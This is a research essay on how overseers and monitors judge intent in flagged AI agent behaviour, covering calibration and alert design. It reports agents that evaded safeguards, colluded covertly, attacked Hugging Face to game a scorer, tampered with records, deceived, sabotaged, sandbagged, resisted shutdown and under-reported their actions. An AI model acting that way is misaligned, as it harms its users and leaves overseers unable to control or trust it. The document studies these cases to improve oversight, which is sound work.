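Many people who use AI agents also supervise them, because the agent asks for permission before certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. These users are also trying to finish their own work, and the agent produces more text than they can read. Experienced developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and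 by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. This could reflect fatigue, but attentive users would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were sensible. Better evidence of fatigue would be that users approve requests more and more quickly, or later regret a growing number of approvals.

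Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows why the approval rate can mislead. New users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped checking every step and watched the whole run instead, which could be better supervision. The figures can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

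Approval fatigue mostly causes people to miss harmful intent, because a tired user lets a harmful action through. It can also mislead a later reviewer. If a user clicked "approve" without reading, the record shows permission for something the user never meant to allow, and an agent that knowingly exploited the user's inattention would look obedient.

### After a publicised incident

A well-known incident could loosen a whole team's criterion at once. This is an inference from research on expectations, and none of the experiments here tested it on people who review AI agents. In the experiments with voices and point-light walkers, people who expected more targets reported more. In a closer parallel, by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, three groups of radiologists read the same chest X-rays after being told different things about how common disease was. Those who expected more disease didn't find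 significantly more of it, but they wrongly reported it more often.

Suppose news of an attack by a similar model raises reviewers' estimate of the share of knowing evasions from 2% to 6%. When they then read the phrase "get around this", they would put the chance of a knowing evasion at 28% instead of 11%. Some rise may be justified, especially if the company uses the same model for similar work, but it is over-reading if the incident has little bearing on the agents under review. A second opinion from the same team offers little protection, because the whole team reads the same news.

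A company could look for each effect in records that it already keeps or could easily start keeping.

| Effect | Direction | Evidence | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-prevalence effect | More misses, fewer false alarms | Strong in visual search (Caruso and colleagues), with support from breast screening (Evans and colleagues); untested on transcripts | Dismissed cases that later proved real, by type of behaviour and by how common it was |
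| Prevalence-induced concept change | More false alarms | Strong for colours, weaker for realistic images (Levari and colleagues; Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe); untested on transcripts | Verdicts on the same borderline transcripts, judged again months later without the earlier verdicts |
| "Cry wolf" effect | More misses; sometimes extra checking of unflagged runs | Laboratory experiments support it; air traffic records mostly don't | Share of flags opened, time before opening, and searches of unflagged transcripts, before and after a run of false alarms |
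| Approval fatigue | More misses | Reports from users and indirect usage figures (Mitchell and colleagues; Anthropic) | Seconds spent on each request, and approvals that users later reversed |
| Publicised incident | More false alarms, possibly fewer misses | Inference from experiments on expectations | Stated probabilities for similar transcripts in the weeks before and after the news |

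## How often overseers of AI systems read intent wrongly

Nobody has published an error rate for the people who judge flagged transcripts. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues reported that companies had either not measured this or not shared the results. Automated monitors have had more attention. Apollo Research has planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to measure what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss. But Anthropic says it hasn't thoroughly tested its summarising stage or the people who read the summaries, and OpenAI hasn't yet set standards for how reliable its own reviewers should be.

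The closest Anthropic came to measuring how often overseers misread intent was a small check of the filter that decides which flags people see. Staff added five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day of ordinary traffic, and the filter forwarded four of them for human review. The filter can therefore miss a real case before anyone reads it, but the check didn't cover how a person would have judged the four it forwarded.

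Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. That would be a big improvement, but the false-alarm rate would still be unknown.

### Audits that included innocent models

The best available substitute is an exercise in which someone judged whole models instead of single transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and he classified all five models correctly.

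Two innocent models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate is F, the chance of clearing both is (1 − F)². That chance falls to 5% only when F reaches 78%:

(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05

An auditor who correctly clears two innocent models out of two could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every rate was equally likely beforehand, gives an estimate of 25%. Likewise, an auditor who catches three saboteurs out of three could have a hit rate as low as 37%. An auditor would have to clear 29 innocent models in a row to show that the false-alarm rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

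Bowman's result also depends on the threshold for judging a model to be a saboteur. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50%, but not at zero, for each benign model. The benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic sells, and one of them, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. In a real audit, staff would have followed up on such signs. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, any chance of sabotage above 2% justifies a report, and by that standard Bowman might well have reported both benign models. Those reports could have been the right decision even though both would have counted as false alarms.

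The task was in some ways easier than reviewing flags. Three of the five models were saboteurs, whereas real intent is probably rare among flagged transcripts. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Even so, the automated auditor working alone identified only one of the three. It almost always noted the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those cases were hard to pick out in its overall report among many examples of erratic behaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

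Anthropic's April risk assessment describes another exercise, in which researchers trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned and compared them with four baseline models. A brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all four misaligned versions and, to a lesser degree, concerning behaviour in all four baselines. The baselines' behaviour turned out to result from how Anthropic had trained them.

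Whether those four findings were false alarms depends on the answer key. If the key records which models the researchers meant to make misaligned, the review raised a false alarm about every innocent model, and the true rate of false alarms is probably at least 47%. If it records which models behaved badly, the review raised no false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 53%. Neither key records what the models themselves intended. A model's deception can be intentional even when a flaw in training explains it.

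In other exercises, audits sometimes missed what they were looking for. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of four teams found the hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. Later, an automated auditor looked for odd behaviour in models instructed to behave oddly. Its misses included a model that deliberately did research badly, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. In the latest exercise in the April assessment, the audit missed a model trained to put bugs into code, but Anthropic's routine monitoring detected the behaviour.

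| Exercise | Who judged | Misaligned models detected | Concerns about ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four teams, all examining one model | 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Instructions to behave oddly | Automated auditor alone | 7 of 10 | Not given |
| Subtle misalignment | Brief manual review | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4, with a real cause |
| Overt sabotage | One person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 judged saboteurs |
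| Latest exercise | Anthropic's audit | 0 of 1 | Not given |

The figures on false alarms therefore come from just six ordinary models. They also concern a model's general tendencies, so they can't be converted into an error rate for judgements about single acts.

### Sorting public reports of scheming

*Scheming in the wild* is closer to what a reviewer does because it examines individual incidents. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception, misbehaviour or alarm. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post out of 9, and 895 scored at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers counted 698 incidents.

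Many of the 183,420 posts didn't accuse an AI system of scheming, because the first filter was designed to keep borderline posts. Others may have described real scheming but lacked a convincing screenshot. The 99.5% figure is therefore not the rate at which the public over-reads intent.

The rules for the second step were much stricter. To score 5, a post needed a transcript or screenshot of behaviour more plausibly explained by scheming, or something related to it, than by a mundane cause. If two scores seemed to fit, the model had to give the lower one. For a score of 7 or more, it had to assess whether a sceptical AI safety researcher would find the incident genuine and noteworthy. The researchers also tried to exclude jokes, promotions, misunderstandings by the user and behaviour from experiments.

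Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182, so the total depends heavily on how the model applied one rule. If a mundane explanation is only slightly less plausible than scheming, it will be true nearly half the time, so a classifier could follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong about a large share of the cases at the boundary.

Two human experts scored 52 of the posts as a check on the AI model's scores. Their agreement with each other was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The model's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. These numbers measure only consistency, because nobody had independently established what happened in each incident. Two people who see the same misleading screenshot can agree and both be wrong, just as readers of reasoning text often agreed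 on the wrong sentence.

More context can make a judgement firmer. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which weren't designed to cause such behaviour, so it is less likely that the agent was just doing what its owner had asked.

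### Lessons from apes that seemed to talk

Some researchers think the whole field tends to read too much intent into AI behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Stories like this convinced many people that apes could form sentences.

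The psychologist Herb Terrace, like earlier researchers, had hoped that a chimpanzee could learn language. But when he recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, he found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have been producing signs almost at random until the food arrived, a possibility that earlier researchers hadn't tested.

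Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, vague theories, and words such as "pretending" that assume a mind. For example, a researcher suggested the website TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and used it on the model's behalf, but the popular story is that GPT-4 itself hired a worker there and claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out robots. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in a study of chess, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But that study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might have been merely bad ones.

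These examples show that over-reading happens but not how often, because Summerfield and colleagues chose them to illustrate an argument. They acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper, and their own paper predates the serious incidents of 2026. They argue that AI safety researchers, many of whom know one another and expect dangerous AI soon, may be prone to see scheming. Company staff may be prone to the opposite error, since they have reasons to hope that an incident was an accident.

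Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence. They are answering the objection that researchers should accept weak evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. Both points can be right, because the possible harm affects whether to restrict an agent but not how likely it is that the agent was scheming.

### What resisting shutdown shows

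The dispute is sharpest over tests in which models seem to avoid being switched off. Summerfield and colleagues describe one in which a model working through a series of maths problems gets a request to shut itself down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even after explicit instructions not to, and observers can easily read this as a wish to survive.

Summerfield and colleagues point out that such tests often give the model conflicting instructions, such as to get as many answers right as possible and to shut down. A model that wavers may only be unsure which instruction matters more. They suggest a harmless comparison in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would call wavering in that case a threat to humanity. They don't run this comparison, though, and it doesn't fully account for the models that disobeyed an explicit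 instruction to allow the shutdown.

To help separate the explanations, researchers could tell the model plainly that shutting down takes priority over the maths, and could request the shutdown when it has no work left.

| Explanation | Shutdown clearly takes priority | No work left to finish |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure which instruction matters more | It shuts down | It shuts down |
| The model puts finishing the task above obeying | It may still resist | It shuts down |
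| The model is trying to keep running | It may still resist | It may still resist |

A model in the second row would be knowingly disobeying people, which would be a serious problem but not self-preservation. A model in the third row could comply in a test and resist elsewhere, so compliance in the test would make self-preservation less likely without ruling it out.

### Measuring deception without deciding on intent

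Another approach is to define misbehaviour so that nobody has to determine what the agent intended, as *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) does for deception. In its simulated company, AI agents divide up work on behalf of four employees. Two have privately told colleagues that they won't work with Bob, who has repeatedly harassed people, but one of them has to. Other agents keep asking for reasons, but the private messages are confidential.

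The researchers checked each reason against the messages and calendars that the agent could read. They counted a reason as false or misleading if it was untrue, or if it was true but the agent gave it in place of its real reason. Of 135 agents built on open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 (79%) gave a false or misleading reason, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

Taraz and colleagues left intent out of the definition because a chain of thought isn't always a faithful record of what drives a model. Intent would also be hard to judge because their agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim, then concluded that it wasn't false and made it anyway. It is unclear whether that is lying, but it misled other people either way.

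The definition still requires some interpretation, because saying that an agent acts systematically towards making someone believe something false is a claim about its goals. In one version of the experiment, an agent could use an optional meeting as an excuse to avoid Bob. The agents didn't use the excuse in a control condition where the employee had no objection to Bob, which supports the claim about their goals.

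A definition like this helps a company because two reviewers can check the same facts. A report that "the agent gave a reason that its own records contradict" is useful even if investigators never find out why the agent gave it.

### When agents did mean it

Overseers can also make the opposite error and explain away deliberate behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By June 2026 it had listed 44 cases in which AI agents took steps that were clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

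METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which partly answers the complaint about contrived scenarios. Of the 44 incidents, 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from anonymous companies. Most of the public ones probably happened in real use.

The list can't provide a base rate because it doesn't include the number of runs that went normally. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose its 18 incidents as the most interesting of a larger number. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Some entries could also be wrongly listed as deliberate, since the public descriptions are often very short. But even if a quarter of the entries were, 33 deliberate cases would remain.

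The missed cases are harder to count because a list of incidents contains only what someone noticed and reported. In April, Anthropic said it hadn't evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expected them to catch blatant misalignment but thought they might miss subtler forms where the evidence was ambiguous.

Anthropic also corrected an overly lenient interpretation when it reassessed the attacks on real systems in September. It has since agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The reversal shows that a company can read too little into its own agents' behaviour, but one case can't show whether this error is more common than reading too much.

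### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

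The agents did coordinate. About 1,200 that should have been isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They assigned one another tasks and agreed on rules for sharing equipment. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own test to gather information for the group. A reviewer who attributed the pattern to coincidence would have missed one of the clearest cases so far of AI agents acting together.

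Each agent's task was to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, though someone who knew only about the break-in could easily guess that they wanted to steal the answers.

Several pieces of evidence support this. The attack grew out of earlier projects on the message board that aimed to trick the scorer. Many of the agents were already confident their task was impossible, and they were often right, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents had also found a general way to work out the required data, but they didn't simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

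This is a good case for what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues warn that people adopt the stance too easily, but here it explains why agents that already had a passing answer kept looking for a way to cheat, which the scoring rules can't explain. It also makes a testable prediction: if the instructions said that the scorer looked only at the data, most agents should submit the data and lose interest in the scorer. Investigators can use this prediction without deciding whether an agent has beliefs in the way a person does.

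The agents' reasoning is also evidence of whether they acted knowingly. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. However, an agent may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. A researcher told METR that training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents, but METR didn't investigate this.

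At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, and some did so on a small scale. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but an altered record could still mislead a person who read it.

Knowing the agents' motive doesn't explain how they came to behave this way. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also find out whether specific training caused the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

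METR's researchers made at least one mistake of their own. They saw the word "PHASEONE" throughout the messages and took it for a stage in one of the agents' large projects. The agents really were carrying out plans, but the researchers learned on their third visit that "PHASEONE" was an agent's name.

Some of the other errors were too lenient. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as something harmless. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to check, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved it. METR's researchers considered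 the behaviour plainly malicious.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no case of its AI analysts lying, but wasn't confident that it would have detected one.

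## Alerts that state how likely intent is

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Someone who receives an alert during an attack has only minutes to interpret it, and may see only a score and a headline such as "agent tried to evade controls". If they believe the headline, they accept a motive that nobody has investigated yet. An alert could instead give the probability of intent as a number, alongside a plain description of what the agent did and how much harm it could do.

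Building such an alert takes five steps. A monitor gives the transcript a raw score, software converts the score into a probability, the probability determines the alert level, the level determines the action, and the wording comes last. Some of these steps have evidence behind them, mostly from outside AI, but none of it covers the whole sequence.

### From a raw score to a probability

A raw score can rank transcripts usefully without being a probability. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), a monitor gives each run a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that someone should flag it. METR sets the cut-off at the score that flags 5% of innocent runs, rather than relying on the stated probability. That fixes the false-alarm rate, but the chance that a flagged run is innocent still depends on how common misbehavior is among all runs.

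Calibrating a score means working out how often past flags with that score involved real intent, which requires flags that investigators have already settled. In an invented example, a monitor scores flags from 1 to 10 for signs of intent, and investigators have settled 1,000 of them and found real intent in 20. The simplest method, binning, groups flags with similar scores and counts the cases of real intent in each group.

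| Band | Scores | Flags | Real cases | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–5 | 900 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 6–8 | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| High | 9–10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |

A new flag with a score of 7 then gets a probability of 7.5%. The drawback is that the probability jumps at each boundary between score ranges. A score of 5 gets 0.4% and a score of 6 gets 7.5%, although the two transcripts may be almost the same.

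Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, replaces the steps with a smooth S-shaped curve:

P(intent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Software chooses the values of a and b that make the known answers most likely. With a = −8 and b = 0.8, which roughly fit the table, a score of 3 means a 0.4% chance of intent, a score of 7 means 8%, and a score of 10, the monitor's highest, means 50%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose the middle band contains one real case among 20 flags with a score of 6, four among 40 with a score of 7, and one among 20 with a score of 8. The rates are 5%, 10% and 5%. The fall from 10% to 5% breaks the assumption, so the method pools the flags scored 7 and 8 and assigns both scores a probability of 5 in 60, or 8.3%. It can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs a lot of data. With only 20 real cases,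 it could easily fit a step to chance variation, so wide bands or Platt's curve would be safer.

The low band is the hardest to calibrate because companies have little reason to investigate flags that look innocent. If a company investigated 100 random flags from that band and found no intent, the true rate of intent could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). If it investigated 150 and found none, that upper limit would fall to about 2%.

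### Checking the probabilities

A reliability diagram plots the share of cases where intent turned out to be real against the probability stated in the alerts. If the probabilities are right, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal shows over-reading, for example where alerts gave a 60% chance of intent and investigators confirmed it in 10% of cases. A point above the diagonal shows under-reading.

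The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised to check weather forecasts, reduces the comparison to one number:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a real case and 0 for any other, and lower scores are better. The three bands score 0.0145. Writing "2%" on every flag scores 0.0196, and writing "0%" on every flag scores 0.02. All of these scores look close to perfect because real cases are rare, so the useful comparison is between the bands and writing "2%" on every flag.

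Suppose a reviewer agrees about the low band but writes 40% on every flag in the middle band and 90% on every flag in the high band. The reviewer puts the bands in the right order but scores 0.026, which is worse than dismissing everything. A company that checked only the order would miss the problem. It should also run the check on new cases, since any method looks better on the data used to fit it.

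Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) also found that models could rank transcripts well and still give inaccurate scores. In the study, 16 models scored 2,904 transcripts of coding agents for severity from 1 to 10. The model that ranked them best, Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, but even the most accurate single models were off by about 0.9 points on average. Averaging the scores of different models helped more than asking one model several times, because repeated answers from the same model share its bias. Models from the same company also tended to make the same mistakes, especially Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so the best combinations used models from different companies.

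These results concern harm, not intent. A group of AI models produced the reference scores, and Apollo's staff agreed with the group in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. A judge could still score well by making the same errors as the group.

### Why calibration doesn't last

The most predictable failure is a change in the base rate. If real cases become rarer and nothing else changes, the odds of intent shrink in proportion:

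new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose better training cuts the real cases among 1,000 flags from 20 to 4. The probability of intent should then fall from 50% to 16% in the high band, and from 7.5% to 1.6% in the middle band. If nobody updates the conversion, the alerts will overstate the probability of intent in every band.

This correction works only if real cases still look the way they did when the calibration was done, which may not be true for long. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If newer agents reveal less in their reasoning, real cases will fall into the low band, and a calibration based on older agents will make them look safe.

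The conversion from scores to probabilities also fails when the monitor is replaced. In one of Apollo Research's transcripts, an agent saved a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public. The reference severity was 2. Sonnet 4.6 also gave it 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another, an agent asked to fix a bug ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference severity was 8, GPT-5.5 gave it 7, and Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. If intent scores differed as much, switching judges could move a flag's score from 2 to 7, which would raise the probability of intent on the Platt curve from 0.2% to 8%.

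Even an edit to the monitor's instructions can change how accurate its scores are. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) removed parts of a 281-line prompt and rescored 1,094 transcripts. Removing the table that explains what each score means raised the average error by 0.08 points but hardly changed the ranking. The error varied far more with the kind of behaviour. With the full prompt, it averaged 0.6 points for unwanted deletions and 1.4 for safety and security problems. A single conversion from scores to probabilities for all tasks would hide such differences, but a separate conversion for each task would be based on very few real cases.

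Creating artificial cases solves only part of the problem. Apollo Research inserts more than 40 types of failure into real coding sessions. This produces many transcripts with known failures, but the researchers decide how common the failures are, so a company would have to correct the probabilities for its own base rate. Intent is even harder to calibrate this way, because when an editing model writes a forbidden act into a transcript, the agent never chose it. Calibrating intent requires cases where investigators have used other means, such as rerunning the task with a clearer prohibition, to determine whether the agent intended the act.

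### From a probability to an action

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to escalate any flag with more than a 2% chance of intent. In the example, those are the flags in the middle and high bands. The table counts each false alarm as one unit.

| Bands escalated | Cases forwarded | Real cases among them | Real cases missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 980 |
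| High | 20 | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| High and middle | 100 | 16 | 4 | 280 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 980 |

Although 84 of the 100 forwarded cases are false alarms, this policy still does the least harm overall. The estimates are rough, but the decision doesn't require exact ones. With this much data, the 95% range for the middle band runs from about 3% to 15%, while the range for the low band reaches only about 1.1%. Escalating the low band would make sense if a miss were more than 224 times as bad as a false alarm.

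The policy leaves four real cases unread, so the company still needs to check random alerts from the low band. Otherwise it would have no way to notice if the number of unread real cases rose to 40.

In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed "likelihood alarms", which show how probable a problem is instead of only whether the alarm has gone off. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that Sorkin's group found these alarms helped people respond correctly when a second task was difficult, but didn't improve performance on the second task. The experiment had only four participants.

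*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) provides the clearest support. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. One version of the system had a single kind of alarm, which was right 43% of the time. The other split the same alerts into alarms that were right 88% of the time and warnings that were right 29%. When participants couldn't check the product themselves, they acted on about 70% of the single alarms. With the graded system, they acted on 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions.

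When participants could check the product, the two groups made equally few wrong decisions. The graded system still saved time because people checked only 37% of its alarms, compared with 92% of the single-level alarms, and they completed more orders. An AI reviewer who can open the transcript is closer to this situation, so graded alerts should speed up the work more than they improve judgement.

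People can also learn to ignore the lower levels of a graded alert. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave each of 44 students one of three systems. The most detailed one described the product as "potentially", "probably" or simply "too high".

| Wording | Alerts that were correct | Alerts people acted on |
|---|---|---|
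| "potentially too high" | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| "probably too high" | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| "too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |

The graded systems led to fewer false alarms than a single alarm, but no fewer misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that participants were treating the four levels as two. Their laboratory later compared such systems with a single alarm that had a stricter threshold, and the single alarm led to the fewest misses.

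These experiments penalized misses and false alarms equally, so participants were right to ignore an alert with an 18% chance of being correct. Ignoring the same alert would be a serious mistake for AI reviewers with a threshold of 2%. Even the middle band in the example, at only 7.5%, is above that threshold. Each level should therefore come with a fixed action, such as "read the full transcript today", so that reviewers don't have to decide whether "possible intent" sounds worth their time.

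Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from grading alerts. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots steered a cursor while watching a traffic display. They detected conflicts no better with three levels of alert than with two. With three levels, their steering was about 7% less accurate in the first experiment, and in both experiments they responded more slowly in some conditions where steering was difficult. One reason may be that the middle level gave them little information. In the first experiment, 10 of the 21 middle-level alerts were for real conflicts, which was close to the overall rate. A level is useful only if it changes what the reader should expect, as the middle band does in the example by raising the chance of intent from 2% to 7.5%.

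### Separate fields for harm and intent

A dangerous act needs stopping whatever its motive, so the alert should have one field for harm and another for intent. Apollo Research's prompt already grades harm separately from intent. For an exposed password, the score depends mainly on who could obtain it and what it unlocks. The prompt also asks for quotations, the relevant message numbers, a likely range for the score and a confidence rating, but it has no field for motive.

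A scale that combines intent and damage is harder to interpret. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that OpenAI designed its highest severity level for behaviour such as coherent scheming, and that no conversation reached it. It isn't obvious where an agent that wipes a database by accident belongs on such a scale, because it could do far more damage than an agent that schemes to avoid a dull task.

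Software can act on the harm field before any person reads the alert. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents as they happen. Apollo says the monitor catches 93% of high-severity failures and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of harmless tool calls. Each wrong block does little harm, but over many long runs they could add to approval fatigue.

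Harm also affects how much evidence of intent justifies an investigation, because it changes the cost of a miss.

| Possible harm | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Investigate intent above | Bands that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4 | 20% | High |
| Serious | 49 | 2% | High and middle |
| Extreme | 999 | 0.1% | All |

Only the threshold changes from row to row, not the probability of intent that the reviewer writes down.

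Intent matters most after the immediate danger has passed. Rewriting an error message may be enough if the agent misread it, but if the agent knowingly got past a rule, staff should look for the same behaviour in its other runs, including harmless ones. A commenter on OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* asked for a detailed analysis of the AI's motives, because they found why it misbehaved more interesting than what it did. If alerts have a separate field for intent, that analysis can take weeks without delaying the decision to stop a run.

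### Rewriting an alert

The original alert in this example has the headline "Agent tried to evade controls" and a score of 7 out of 10. It concerns the coding agent that used a script to download a blocked package. The same flag could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Acts | A company rule blocked a package download. The agent then requested the same package from the same address with a script, which worked. Its final report mentions the repaired build but not the script. |
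| Harm | Minor to serious. The package is now installed in a test system, and staff can remove it. No related action is in progress. |
| Intent | 6 of 80 past flags with similar scores involved an agent that knowingly got past a rule (7.5%). |
| Other explanations | In 52 of the 80, the agent retried whatever failed. In 22, it misread the error message. |
| Concealment | No separate estimate. It can't be more likely than intent. |
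| What would change the estimate | Rerun the task with an error message that plainly forbids the download. |
| Action | Read the full transcript today. No need to stop the agent. |
| Basis | Versions of the monitor and agent, date of the last calibration, and a link to the transcript. |

The old headline would be wrong for 74 of the 80 flags in this band. The harm field gives a range because the record doesn't show what the package can do. If the harm were certain to be minor, the intent alone wouldn't justify an investigation.

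Category names can also imply intent, so they need the same care as headlines. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset. It defines the term as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, which an agent could do by accident. "Weakened monitoring without permission" would describe the same act without suggesting a purpose.

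The intent field gives counts as well as a percentage because people often reason better with counts. McDowell and Jacobs combined many experiments in 2017 and found that people who had to work out a probability from a base rate and a test result got it right 4% of the time with percentages and 24% of the time with natural frequencies such as "6 of 80". Reviewers don't have to do this calculation because the alert gives them the answer, so counts may help them less. Counts also show how little data an estimate rests on, so "10 of 20" rightly looks less certain than "50%".

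A reviewer also has to avoid counting evidence twice. Suppose the agent's reasoning contains the phrase "get around this", which in the earlier example was six times as common in knowing evasions as in innocent cases. If the monitor didn't read the reasoning, the phrase could raise the probability from 7.5% to about 33%. If the monitor did read it, the score of 7 already reflects the phrase, and the probability stays at 7.5%. The alert should therefore list what the monitor read. It should also link to the transcript, because *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* argues that a single number for scheming isn't safe to report on its own, since some errors appear only when a person reads the runs.

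| Component | Status | Evidence or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score from an AI judge | Tested in monitoring | Agrees closely with reference scores, which also came from AI models |
| Averaging judges from different companies | Tested in monitoring | Improves severity scores; no results for intent |
| Blocking an action because of its harm | Tested in monitoring | Figures from the maker |
| Converting scores into probabilities | Tested elsewhere | Standard in forecasting; needs settled cases of intent |
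| Graded alert levels | Tested elsewhere | Helped plant operators, didn't help pilots |
| Counts alongside percentages | Tested elsewhere | Helps with calculation; effect on alerts unknown |
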